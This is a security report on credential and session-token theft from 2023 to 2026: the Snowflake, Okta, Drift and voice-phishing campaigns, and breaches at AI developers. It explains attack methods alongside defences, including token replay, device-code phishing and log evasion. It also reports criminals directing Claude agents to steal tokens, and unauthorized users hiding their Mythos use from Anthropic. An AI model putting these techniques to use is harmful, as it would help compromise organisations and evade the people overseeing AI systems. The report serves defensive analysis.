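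A court sentenced Cameron Wagenius, an American soldier on active duty at the time of the crimes, to 70 months in prison on 25 September 2026. Markovic (2026), in *Ex-US soldier gets 70 months for role in AT&T, Snowflake data thefts*, reports that the court also ordered him to pay $294,978 in restitution. His case concerned at least ten organisations and a conspiracy that began in April 2023, well before the Snowflake thefts, and the group got some of its credentials with a hacking tool he had helped to develop. His sentence therefore doesn't show how a court would punish the Snowflake thefts alone.

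The indictment also charges John Binns, an American who was living in Turkey, as 404 Media's *Here’s the Indictment Against the Alleged Snowflake and AT&T Hacker* reported. Unnamed sources told KrebsOnSecurity that Turkey had released him from prison and given him citizenship. If so, he is unlikely to stand trial in the United States, because Turkish law forbids extraditing citizens.

### Whether Snowflake should have required MFA

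Snowflake said from the beginning that nobody had breached its platform, and in early June 2024 it published a joint statement to that effect with Mandiant and the security firm CrowdStrike. Hudson Rock, another security firm, had claimed in a post that attackers used a Snowflake employee's account to reach customers' data. It deleted the post and later suggested that Snowflake had threatened legal action.

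Deleting a post doesn't show that it was wrong, particularly if lawyers were involved. Hudson Rock and SOS Intelligence each found a Snowflake employee's credentials in stolen data. Snowflake said it had no evidence that anyone had compromised the platform credentials of current or former staff, according to iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments*. Both statements can be true, since employees have passwords for many things, and neither security firm alleged that anyone had used these credentials against customers. Mandiant was working with Snowflake, so it was not wholly independent. But the court documents in Moucka's case also say that the group used stolen login credentials, and they don't mention a flaw in the platform or a stolen employee account.

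Snowflake was therefore probably right about how the attackers got in, but its critics objected that it let customers protect large amounts of personal data with a password alone. Duo wrote that the campaign had raised questions about Snowflake's own policies. Snowflake included MFA in its product and strongly recommended it for administrators, but users had to enrol themselves. A customer that wanted all its staff to use MFA thus depended on each of them to enrol, including contractors who might use the account only a few times a year.

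In Snowflake's defence, its customers are businesses, many of them with security teams, and they knew what data they had stored. Most also avoided the attack. The 165 amount to little more than 1 percent of the more than 13,000 customers Snowflake has today. Compulsory MFA would also have broken automated jobs that sign in with a password at night, when nobody is there to approve the sign-in.

The 1 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The attackers could enter only accounts for which they had a password, so other customers may have been just as poorly protected but not had their passwords stolen. Requiring MFA does create a problem for automated jobs, but a provider can exempt them or give them another way to sign in, and still require MFA of people. Snowflake ran the sign-in page, so it could see better than any customer how many accounts lacked a second factor. The customers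 were careless, but Snowflake's default is probably a large part of the reason so many of them left MFA off.

On 10 June 2024, Snowflake said it was working on a plan to require MFA or network restrictions. It has since required MFA by default for users of accounts created from October 2024 onwards, according to Jungco (2026), in *Snowflake Hacker Pleads Guilty in 100M-Person Breach*. It planned to block password-only sign-in for the remaining users between August and October 2026, more than two years after the thefts. KrebsOnSecurity reports that Snowflake also made its password requirements stricter. Stricter requirements make passwords harder to guess, but they don't stop infostealers from copying them.

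As more services require MFA, passwords become less useful to thieves. Trend Micro's *From Stealers to Systems* reports that infostealer operators now prioritize session tokens and cookies. Trend Micro has a commercial interest here because it sells protection against such malware, but the shift is what one would expect.

### Okta's support system, October 2023

Attackers can steal a session token without putting malware on the victim's computer. In the autumn of 2023, attackers found tokens in files that customers had sent to Okta's support staff.

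When a web page isn't working properly, a support engineer may ask the customer for a HAR file, a recording of everything the browser exchanged with the site, to help reproduce the fault. The file contains the cookies that the browser sent, including the session token, unless someone removes them first. If Ana, the employee in the earlier example, is an Okta administrator and sends such a file, anyone who opens it before her session ends can use her administrator rights.

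Okta reported that an attacker had been in its support system from 28 September to 17 October 2023 and had opened files belonging to 134 customers. The attacker used tokens from these files to take over sessions at five of those customers. Three of the five published their own reports of the incident: the password-manager company 1Password, the security firm BeyondTrust, and Cloudflare. At the end of November, Okta added that the attacker had downloaded the names and email addresses of nearly all users of the support system. That list was useful for phishing because many of those users administered their companies' Okta tenants.

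The attacker got in with the password of a service account, an account for a program instead of a person. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a work laptop, and Chrome had saved the password to that profile. Okta thought someone had most likely compromised the employee's Google account or a personal device. The year before, Cisco had lost a password saved in a personal Google account.

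Customers noticed the intrusion before Okta did. 1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September and BeyondTrust on 2 October, but Okta did not shut the attacker out until 17 October. Okta had been searching its logs for views of support cases, but the attacker had gone directly to the list of files, which produced a different kind of log entry. Okta eventually identified the service account from an IP address that BeyondTrust supplied.

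Cloudflare's FIDO2 keys defeated the phishing texts of 2022 but did not stop the attacker who took a Cloudflare token from Okta's support system. After sign-in, the identity provider checks the token, not the key, so a stolen token is just as easy to misuse if an employee signed in with a hardware key as with a text-message code.

### The credentials Cloudflare did not replace

Cloudflare detected the intrusion on 18 October and removed the attacker before he reached customers' data. It then had to replace the thousands of credentials he might have seen. It missed four (one access token and the credentials of three service accounts) because it wrongly believed they were unused.

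In mid-November attackers used these four credentials to enter Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database, and later its source code. Cloudflare discovered them on 23 November and cut off their access the next day. It reported in February 2024 that they had viewed 120 code repositories. It could not tell whether they had copied 76 of these out of its network, so it assumed they had. It found no effect on customers' data and said the attackers were probably working for a government.

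Cloudflare had missed at most one credential in five hundred, but that was enough for the attacker to get in. It had wrongly believed that the missed credentials were unused. This mistake is easy to make with service accounts, since no employee notices a strange sign-in or complains when the account stops working. It is safer to switch off a credential that seems unused. If something breaks, the company learns that the credential was in use and can issue a new one.

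Cloudflare then replaced more than 5,000 credentials, including many that it had no particular reason to think stolen.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Each token in Okta's support files represented a person's session. Companies also issue tokens to connect one application to another, and these often last much longer. For example, Drift, a website chat tool owned by the sales-software firm Salesloft, could record enquiries in Salesforce, where a company kept its customer records. An administrator at the company approved the connection once. Drift then stored a token and used it whenever it needed to, without anyone entering a password or touching a security key.

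Drift held such tokens for all its connected customers in one place. Salesloft reported that an attacker had access to its account on GitHub, a code-storage service, between March and June 2025. The attacker then moved into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Salesloft did not say how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

From 8 to 18 August the attackers used the tokens to copy data from the customers' Salesforce systems. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations might be affected, over four times as many as in the Snowflake campaign. The attackers searched the copied text for more credentials, including Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake. Customers often paste credentials into support requests, much as administrators had sent their tokens to Okta. Cloudflare, again one of the victims, found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen data and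 replaced them all. It had seen no sign that anyone had misused them.

Securing its own sign-in page would not have protected a victim, because the connection between Drift and Salesforce did not use the keys its employees signed in with. Nor could the company have changed a stolen token it did not know about. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens at once, which ended the attackers' access to Salesforce.

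Okta was also a target, but it said the attempt failed because its Salesforce system accepted Drift's token only from approved internet addresses. Snowflake's customers had lacked this control, known as a network allow list. It works better for connections between applications than for people, because a program usually runs from a few fixed addresses.

### Limiting what a stolen token can do

The simplest way to limit the use of a stolen token is to make it expire sooner. If a token lasts 12 hours and a thief copies it at a random moment, he has six hours on average to use it. With a one-hour token, he has 30 minutes. Stored files and infostealer logs may take days to reach a buyer, and by then a short-lived token may have expired.

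A short token lifetime matters less against an attacker who acts quickly. BeyondTrust said that somebody tried to use its administrator's token within 30 minutes of the upload to Okta. The company's rules blocked the attacker from the administrator's console, but the attacker used the same token through another interface to create an account. That account would have kept working after the token expired if BeyondTrust had not found and disabled it. A service can guard against this by asking for the hardware key again before anyone creates an account, adds a second factor or changes a sign-in rule, because someone who has stolen only the token can't provide the key.

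Short token lifetimes can also give less protection than they seem to. Many applications receive a short-lived access token and a refresh token, which they exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. A thief who steals the refresh token can keep renewing his access. Some services therefore make each refresh token valid for only one use. If the thief and the real application both present the same token, the service can detect that it was copied and revoke access.

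Binding a token to a device limits what a thief can do with a copy. The device signs a reply with a private key, as a FIDO2 key does, but it has to do so whenever it uses or renews the token, not just at sign-in. The private key ideally sits in a security chip that won't release it, so a thief who has copied only the token can't produce the signature. Google has designed a version for Chrome, called Device Bound Session Credentials, in which cookies expire quickly and the browser has to prove that it still holds the key to get new ones. A HAR file from such a browser would contain a short-lived cookie that the thief couldn't renew.

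Binding does not help when the attacker controls the device. Malware on Ana's laptop can act through her browser while she is signed in, as the attacker at Sitel did through a support engineer's session. For a service like Drift, the protection depends on where it keeps the private keys. If they are stored with the tokens, a thief takes both. If they are in separate hardware, he can use them only until Drift removes him from its systems.

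After the 2023 breach, Okta offered a weaker form of binding for administrators, which ends a session when it moves to a different network. An administrator who goes from the office to home has to sign in again. This would have hindered the thief who took tokens from the support files, unless he could connect through the victim's network. Cloudflare released a tool that removes session tokens from a HAR file before anyone sends it.

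## Voice phishing of cloud accounts, 2025–2026, and the use of AI in it

The thieves who took Drift's tokens in August 2025 used connections that companies had approved long before. Earlier that year, other attackers had begun phoning employees and persuading them to approve new ones. These callers posed as the company's help desk, whereas Scattered Spider's callers phoned the help desk and posed as employees.

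A company can set a strict procedure for its help desk agents and limit what they may reset, but an attacker posing as an IT worker can phone anyone on the staff, which gives the attacker many more people to try. An employee who has doubts can hang up and dial the help desk's usual number, while an agent often can't call an honest employee back because the employee has lost their phone.

The caller usually either sends the employee to a relay page or has them approve an application on a genuine site. A FIDO2 key stops the relay page but does little to prevent the approval.

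### Salesforce accounts, 2025

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes a group, labelled UNC6040, that phoned employees, often in the English-speaking branches of multinational companies, and posed as IT support. The callers wanted the customer records their companies kept in Salesforce, and did not exploit any flaw in Salesforce to get them.

Data Loader is Salesforce's program for importing and exporting data in bulk. Companies can connect it to their Salesforce accounts, as many had done with Drift. The attacker set up his own copy, often modified, with a connection code. Over the phone, he guided an employee to Salesforce's page for connecting applications and had them enter the code. This linked his copy to the company's account and let him search and export the company's data. In some cases he had renamed the program "My Ticket Portal" to fit his claim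 to be from IT support.

Suppose Ana, the employee in the earlier example, gets this call. She is on the genuine Salesforce site, so her FIDO2 key works normally. If she signed in that morning, she may not need it. The attacker's application then receives its own token, like the one Drift had. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026), a government agency, lists a new authorisation with no MFA challenge in the logs as one sign of such a call.

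Some companies noticed the intrusion in time to limit the damage. One cut off an attacker who had copied about 10 percent of its Salesforce data. In another case, the attacker ran small test queries, then quickly exported whole tables. Google's analysts saw clear differences in skill between intrusions, which suggests that several people carried them out.

The callers also asked some employees for passwords and MFA codes, or sent them to a fake Okta page. They used these credentials to take data from other services, including Okta and Microsoft 365. The group later replaced Data Loader with its own scripts, which collected the data automatically. It also began registering its applications through hacked accounts at unrelated organisations, which made the thefts harder to trace.

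On 5 August 2025, Google added to its 4 June warning that the same kind of attack had hit one of its own corporate Salesforce systems in June. The system held contact details and notes about small and medium businesses. Google said that the attackers retrieved data briefly before it cut off their access, and got only "basic and largely publicly available business information", such as names and contact details. It did not say how many businesses were affected or what the caller had told the employee. Because Google gave only the month, it is unclear whether the theft came before or after the warning.

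Even public contact details help an attacker pose as Google to its customers, just as the list of Okta's support users could help someone pose as Okta. But the loss was small compared with what a company's main customer database might contain.

The extortion sometimes began months after the theft. People claiming to be ShinyHunters called or emailed an employee and demanded payment in bitcoin within 72 hours. Google's analysts track the extortion under a separate label, UNC6240, because the delay could mean that the thieves had passed the data to a partner. The analysts thought the extortionists probably used the ShinyHunters name to increase the pressure.

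Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends letting only a few trusted administrators approve new applications. Like limiting what a help desk can reset, this works because an attacker cannot talk an employee into granting a permission she doesn't have. The group also recommends accepting connections only from approved internet addresses, the control that stopped attackers from using Drift's stolen token to get into Okta's Salesforce system.

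### Calls against single sign-on, early 2026

An employee's single sign-on account may open dozens of services, whereas an application approved in Salesforce gives access to Salesforce data. In January 2026, Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) warned that callers connected with the ShinyHunters name were stealing single sign-on credentials and enrolling their own devices as second factors. The Hacker News (2026), relaying Mandiant's findings, reported that one group told employees they had to update their MFA settings and sent them to fake sign-in pages. The group then copied data from the companies' cloud applications. The extortion had also become more aggressive and now included harassing the victims' staff.

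*Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026), written by Google analysts, gives the fullest account of how such a call works. It describes a group calling itself BlackFile that had targeted dozens of organisations in North America, Australia and the United Kingdom since early 2026. The group hired people to make its calls, and they often rang employees' personal mobile phones, which the company's security tools could not monitor.

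The caller said the company was moving everyone to passkeys or required an MFA update, and sent the employee to a relay page. The employee gave the code or approved the request, thinking it was part of the setup, and the attacker immediately registered his own device. If the employee received a security alert during the call, it fit what the caller had already said.

The passkey story is plausible because security agencies do tell companies to adopt passkeys. A company making the change has probably told its staff to expect instructions, so the call fits what they have heard. Once an employee can sign in only with a passkey, the relay page can collect nothing useful. Staff are therefore most at risk during the changeover, when they expect setup requests and their old codes still work.

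Filters that block newly registered web addresses, which Cloudflare adopted after the phishing texts of 2022, catch only some of these pages. BlackFile sometimes used an address within minutes of registering it, which such a filter could block. But the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says that attackers increasingly put the victim's name in front of an address they already hold, so the address need not be newly registered. A company's filter also may not cover an employee's own phone.

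Once inside, BlackFile's members searched for words such as "confidential" and used scripts to copy files, in one case more than a million. They sometimes used a stolen session token to fetch documents in a way that Microsoft's logs recorded as "accessed" instead of "downloaded". Many security teams look mainly for downloads, so they could miss a theft that had been logged.

BlackFile typically first demanded millions of dollars and often came down to a low six-figure sum when the victim negotiated. If a company did not answer, the group flooded its staff with emails and left threatening voicemails for executives. In severe cases it used swatting, making a false emergency report to send armed police to someone's address. By mid-May, Larsen and colleagues had not seen the group publish any victim's data in full.

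They judged that BlackFile was independent of ShinyHunters, although it had used the ShinyHunters name at least once. Other groups are harder to tell apart. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Google uses several labels for a group called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters because it seems to combine members of Scattered Spider, Lapsus$ and ShinyHunters, many of whom come from the same chat channels. An extortion note signed "ShinyHunters" is therefore poor evidence of who made the call.

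The Canadian alert describes the same methods and comes from an agency that doesn't sell security products, but it cites Mandiant's research, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

### The Microsoft 365 campaign

BlackFile's leak site went offline in late April 2026 and returned briefly on 11 May with a message that the group was shutting down "under this name". Similar calls continued. On 4 September, the security firm Arctic Wolf published a report on a campaign against Microsoft 365 and other cloud services, according to RH-ISAC's *Arctic Wolf Releases Cordial Spider/PREY-0058 Report of IT Help Desk Vishing*. The campaign's extortion notes used the names BlackFile, Redact, Pink, Helix and Cinder.

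Arctic Wolf's researchers wrote that the names might belong to affiliates or to a group that kept changing its brand. They had moderate confidence that Cinder was a continuation of Pink, because Cinder's leak site listed organisations that Pink's phishing pages had targeted.

The callers mostly targeted directors, vice presidents and other executives, and some IT staff, according to Arctic Wolf's *Active Cloud Data Theft and Extortion Campaign Targeting Microsoft 365*. Executives' accounts often give access to confidential documents across many departments. The callers told their targets to set up a passkey or MFA and sent them to a relay page, which captured the session token. An operator controlled the page by hand for each victim, according to Help Net Security's *IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access*.

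The attackers then signed in through residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary home internet connections. To Microsoft's systems, the sign-ins looked like those of an employee working from home. Rules that block sign-ins from foreign countries or known VPNs might not stop them. A rule that accepts sign-ins only from company-managed computers would be harder to get around, because the attacker would have the token but not the computer.

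Arctic Wolf saw no malware on the victims' computers, so anti-malware software had nothing to detect. The attackers copied email and files, usually without encrypting or destroying anything, and often sent their demand before the security team noticed the first sign-in.

The attackers used the names of hundreds of real companies in their false web addresses. Much like Group-IB's list of organisations in the 0ktapus campaign, this is a count of companies they imitated, not companies they breached. Most were American, in fields such as construction, healthcare, property and finance, so the campaign is evidence about the method more than about technology firms as targets.

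Arete's *Helix Extortion Group Debuts in SharePoint Data Theft Attacks* describes a variation that could defeat FIDO2 keys. The caller often poses as the employee's manager, with a false caller ID, and leads the employee through a device-code sign-in. This method is meant for devices such as televisions, on which it is awkward to type a password. The device shows a short code, and the user enters it on the genuine sign-in page on a phone or laptop. If the attacker started the process, the employee's approval signs in the attacker's device. As with the connection code at Salesforce, the employee uses the key on the genuine site but gives the attacker access. A company can prevent this by switching off device-code sign-in for employees who don't need it.

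Arctic Wolf advises companies to tell employees that IT staff will never call or text them unexpectedly about registering a passkey. This rule is useful only if the IT department follows it, because employees who regularly get genuine calls of this kind have no reason to hang up on a false one.

### How common voice phishing is

The most widely quoted figures come from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which covers break-ins the firm investigated in 2025. The figures include only cases where investigators could tell how the attacker got in.

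| Way in | Share of investigations |
|---|---|
| Software exploits | 32% |
| Voice phishing | 11% |
| Access gained earlier by another group | 10% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% |
| Compromised websites and malicious adverts | 8% |
| Email phishing | 6% |
| Insiders | 6% |
| Break-in at a supplier | 5% |
| Other | 13% |

Voice phishing came second, far behind software exploits, which accounted for 32 percent. The methods that work through people and their credentials also total 32 percent, with voice phishing, email phishing and stolen credentials making up 26 percent and insiders the rest. These categories don't fit this report's subject perfectly. For example, some phishing emails deliver malware, and most of the insiders were North Korean IT workers whom the companies had unknowingly hired.

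The 11 percent also combines calls to employees with calls to help desks. Mandiant gives an example of each, the Salesforce thefts and Scattered Spider's reset requests, but does not give separate shares. The figure therefore does not show whether calls to employees have become more common than calls to help desks.

The 11 percent figure also doesn't measure how often calls succeed, because companies usually hire Mandiant after a serious break-in, and a call that an employee ends after ten seconds never enters the data. Mandiant's customers may also differ from other companies. The high-tech sector accounted for 17 percent of its cases, more than any other sector, but that could partly reflect which companies can afford to hire it.

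Voice phishing was not among the three most common ways in for Asia and the Pacific, or for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where email phishing was second with 12 percent. Its share in the Americas was therefore probably higher than the global figure, which would fit the callers' preference for English-speaking staff. FIR Risk's *The Breach Starts With a Phone Call* cites a higher figure from the Mandiant report for break-ins to cloud services, 23 percent, which made voice phishing the most common way in.

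Mandiant says that voice phishing increased noticeably in 2025, while email phishing fell from 22 percent of cases in 2022 to 14 percent in 2024 and 6 percent in 2025. Mandiant also refined its categories for 2025 to separate live conversations from bulk messages. This could explain some of the change in 2025, although email phishing was already declining.

CrowdStrike found that voice-phishing incidents doubled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Billy Hurley reports in IT Brew. Without the starting number, a doubling could mean an increase from 20 to 40 or from 2,000 to 4,000. The increase could also partly reflect a change in CrowdStrike's customers or in how its analysts classify incidents.

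Mandiant and CrowdStrike sell security services and benefit when companies worry about a new threat, but they also have evidence that outsiders lack. The direction of the trend is believable because several firms and a government agency describe it, although the exact share is much less certain. Cisco Talos, for example, found that 37 percent of its cases with a known entry point in the third quarter of 2026 began with phishing, down from more than 50 percent in the previous quarter, according to Help Net Security's *Fake IT help desk callers got by on little more than names*. Software exploits accounted for 33 percent. Mandiant's figures for voice and email phishing add up to only 17 percent, so the result depends heavily on the period, the customers and what each firm counts as phishing.

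### AI agents and stolen tokens

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) says that attackers increasingly use AI to save time on research, social engineering and writing malware. But Kutscher (2026), the head of Mandiant's consulting business, attributes the vast majority of breaches to human and systemic failures. In his summary, *M-Trends 2026*, he writes that he does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI".

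Stronger evidence of AI's role comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes several people who used the company's Claude models for data theft and extortion. Anthropic suspected that they were affiliates of ShinyHunters. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same person then copied more than 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens for Microsoft's identity provider, covering more than 40 companies' tenants, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

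That is about one set of tokens a minute, but the rate is a poor measure of what AI added. The tokens came from a session store, where a service keeps the records of signed-in users. Anyone who can read such a store can copy thousands of tokens at once, with or without AI, so the number of tokens in the Anthropic case depended largely on how many the provider kept in that store. Similarly, BlackFile used a script to download more than a million files from one victim.

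AI probably did more to reduce the skill and labour that the thefts required. Anthropic says operators often set a general goal and let the AI examine the victim's systems, write scripts and try again until it succeeded. The operator might not understand those systems. In one break-in, the attackers used a single stolen developer token to take full control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours. Transport for London discovered its attackers the day after they got in, which would be too late to stop an attack that fast.

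A French-speaking member of the group looked for credentials on a much larger scale. He used ten cloud servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. He also collected stolen GitHub access tokens. Most of his confirmed break-ins used credentials from these two sources. He searched the apps with TruffleHog, an existing program for finding secrets in code, so he did not need AI to search so many.

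Anthropic lists voice phishing among the group's methods but says that most of its intrusions began with compromised credentials, and nothing described above required a phone call. The case is good evidence that AI can speed up what an attacker does after getting a credential, but it shows little about whether AI makes phishing calls more convincing.

Anthropic can see what users asked its models to do, which gives it better evidence than an investigator who has only the victim's logs. However, it selected these cases because they were notable, and it did not compare them with similar thefts done without AI. It also has an incentive to show that its models are capable and that it catches people who misuse them. It only suspects that the users were ShinyHunters affiliates.

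### Cloned voices and persuasion

Software can now imitate a particular person's voice during a live conversation. In TechTarget's *Real-world AI voice cloning attack*, Rob Shapland describes using such software in an authorised test. A large business had hired him to try to get into a senior employee's email account.

Shapland found the man's email address online and a password in data from old breaches. The man had apparently used the same password for several accounts, and it worked for his company account. The login then required a second factor, Microsoft's authenticator app with number matching.

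Shapland used ElevenLabs, a commercial voice generator, to clone the voice of one of the company's senior IT staff from an hour-long conference talk. Shapland says that three seconds of audio can be enough. He phoned the employee in the cloned voice, said that the IT team was doing maintenance on his account, and asked him to enter the number. The employee, who had been with the company for 15 years, did so.

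This was one successful call to one person, and Shapland, who sells such tests, is the only source for it. He did not report trying the same call in his own voice. The employee might have believed any confident caller who claimed to be from IT, especially when the sign-in request appeared on his phone at the right moment. In 2022, Cisco's attackers persuaded an employee using callers with various accents. Shapland's attack also needed the reused password, which he got without AI. A FIDO2 key would have stopped the attack because there would have been no number to type.

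Voice cloning should matter more when the victim knows the person being imitated. Many employees have never spoken to the IT worker a caller claims to be, but most would recognise their manager's voice. Helix's callers often claim to be the victim's manager.

Surveys can't show how often criminals do this, because people can't reliably report it. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit, asked 5,000 adults about deepfakes (imitations made with AI). Hurley reports that about 36 percent said they had received a deepfake phone or video call, and 29 percent of those, or roughly one in ten of everyone surveyed, said the caller had posed as a colleague or employer. Anyone who believed a good imitation would not have counted it, and some people may have mistaken an ordinary scam for a deepfake.

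AI could also help attackers by choosing what to say. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. These results make it plausible that AI could improve a phone scam, but the tasks are different. A donor knows she is being asked for money and decides whether to give it, whereas an employee who gets a call from a fake help desk usually thinks she is following a routine instruction. The caller therefore depends more on her trust than on a good argument.

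### How little the callers needed

Mandiant warns that attackers are using AI for highly personalised deception, but the impersonation attacks that Cisco Talos investigated in the third quarter of 2026 were much simpler. The attackers posed as help desk staff by phone, email and Microsoft Teams, and persuaded employees to give them remote control of their computers. One of these attacks ended in ransomware.

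Aliza Johnson, a researcher at Talos, told Help Net Security that the attackers seemed to know employees' names and email addresses and how IT support usually works. Beyond that, she saw "no clear evidence of deep company- or victim-specific profiling". Their targets varied, which suggested they were looking for anyone who would cooperate. One victim called the attackers after a generic browser pop-up displayed a false support number. The attackers Arctic Wolf described were more selective, but they could have chosen executives using little more than a company website or a professional networking profile.

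Talos's finding is based on several cases rather than a survey. It describes how much the callers knew and doesn't show whether they used AI. An attacker could have used a chatbot to plan a call without leaving any trace at the victim company. But the finding suggests that using AI to research each employee would have added little to these attacks, since a detailed profile is unlikely to make much difference if a name and an email address are enough.

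AI might increase the threat more by making calls cheaper, and so more numerous, than by making them more persuasive. To use invented numbers, if a hired caller makes 40 calls a day and 2 percent succeed, that is an average of 0.8 successes a day. An AI that was twice as persuasive would raise the average to 1.6 with the same number of calls. An AI that was no more persuasive but could make 4,000 calls a day would succeed about 80 times.

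The campaigns of 2026 had not reached that point, as far as investigators have reported. BlackFile paid people to make its calls, and someone controlled the relay page by hand for each victim Arctic Wolf studied. Attackers would have to automate both jobs to call thousands of employees a day. Calling at that scale would also make them easier to notice, because many employees at the same company would receive the same strange call and some would report it.

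## Incidents at AI developers and their suppliers, 2023–2026

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's report used an AI company's models to attack other firms, but outsiders have also broken into AI companies. None of the incidents below is known to have begun with a call to an AI developer's help desk. Most of the intruders got in through a supplier, a contractor's worker or shared code, and in one case the method of entry has never been made public.

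### OpenAI's internal forum, 2023

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, gave the first detailed public account. It relies on two anonymous sources, who said the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models.

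OpenAI's executives told the staff about the breach in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, because they believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The basis for this belief is unclear.

*OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) quotes OpenAI's statement that it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue". The issue could have been a software flaw, a stolen password or a badly configured account, so the statement does little to show how the hacker got in.

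A Reuters report published by NDTV in November 2026, *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, adds that the hacker took details about GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI replied that he had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. If Reuters is right about GPT-4, that reply is not very reassuring, because it means details of the company's most important model were in channels every employee could read.

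The breach also caused a dispute inside the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, had written a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", in which he argued that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared it with some board members after the breach. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, by his account for leaking other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI denied dismissing him over his security concerns.

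### The text message to Mixpanel, November 2025

Mixpanel, an analytics company, measured how people used the website where developers manage their OpenAI accounts. *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025) reports that Mixpanel confirmed an attacker had got in through a fraudulent text message. The method resembles the phishing texts at Twilio, but here the attacker deceived a supplier of OpenAI, not OpenAI itself.

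OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says that Mixpanel noticed the attacker on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI announced the theft the next day. The attacker had exported names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details, and user and organisation ID numbers. OpenAI said the attacker had not obtained chats, passwords, payment details, session tokens or API keys, the credentials customers' programs use to connect to OpenAI's models.

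OpenAI had a copy of the exported data and could check what was in it, but it had to rely on Mixpanel to determine whether the attacker had taken anything else, much as Okta had relied on Sitel.

In December, OpenAI corrected its description of who was affected. The first version mentioned only API users, but the data also covered some ChatGPT users, including people who had sent requests to the help centre. OpenAI said it had notified all of them at the start.

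OpenAI warned that criminals could use the data for phishing. An email with the recipient's correct name, organisation and user ID is more convincing than one with only a name, and many of the people on the list manage their companies' access to OpenAI. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and said it would raise its security requirements for all suppliers.

### Claude Mythos and the Mercor data, April 2026

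According to The Star, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the New York Times in 2024 that it would probably not be hugely harmful to society if someone else had the company's latest model. Two years later Anthropic released Claude Mythos, which is good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected companies and non-profits. A small group of other people got access anyway, according to a Bloomberg report that Tom's Hardware relayed in *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*.

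One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access to Anthropic's services. The group reportedly guessed the model's online location from the names Anthropic had used for earlier models, which it knew from data stolen from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models.

If a company puts its test models at web addresses that combine a project name with a version number, someone who has seen two of these addresses can probably guess a third. This should be harmless, because the server should block anyone without permission to use that particular model. Either the worker's existing access was enough to pass this check, or the server made no separate check for Mythos.

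Mercor had lost its data through another supplier. A group called TeamPCP had compromised LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used, and attackers calling themselves Lapsus$ then used it to get into Mercor. They allegedly took about four terabytes, including job candidates' personal information. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor afterwards. The original Lapsus$ carried out its last known attacks in 2022, so the name is weak evidence of who these attackers were.

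Tom's Hardware concludes that Anthropic "was breached because of a breach at Mercor". That probably overstates the role of the stolen data. A naming pattern is of little use without access to the server, so the worker's access was probably more important. The article also attributes the LiteLLM breach to "fake security credentials" from the company Delve. If this means compliance certificates, as seems likely, they could explain why customers trusted LiteLLM but not how the attackers got in.

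The group reportedly used Mythos only for simple tasks, such as making websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. Using a model this way doesn't give anyone its weights. Anthropic could end the group's access by blocking its accounts, but it couldn't take back a copy of the weights.

### Malicious packages at OpenAI, March and May 2026

Programmers build much of their software from packages, which are shared code downloaded from public collections such as npm. If an attacker slips malware into a popular package, it reaches every computer that installs the new version, even if the user never answers a scam call or enters a password on a fake login page.

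On 31 March 2026, an automated job that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications downloaded a malicious version of the Axios package. The job had access to OpenAI's code-signing certificate. OpenAI says in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that the malware probably failed to copy the certificate, partly because of the order in which the job's steps ran. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway.

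The company blamed its own configuration. Part of the job followed a label that could point to different code over time, instead of a fixed version, and the job accepted new packages immediately. Waiting a few days before accepting a package helps because other people may discover malware in it in the meantime. Cloudflare used the same idea when it restricted access to web addresses less than a day old. The delay also holds back security fixes, so a company needs a quick way to make exceptions.

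OpenAI was still introducing the waiting period when the next attack came. On 11 May, TeamPCP released 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building web applications, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. Attackers compromised more than 170 packages that day in the wider campaign.

TeamPCP got malicious TanStack packages published without a stolen npm password. The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* explains that the attackers' code took over TanStack's own release system while it was running, and the system then published them. Checking only where a package came from might therefore not have caught the attack.

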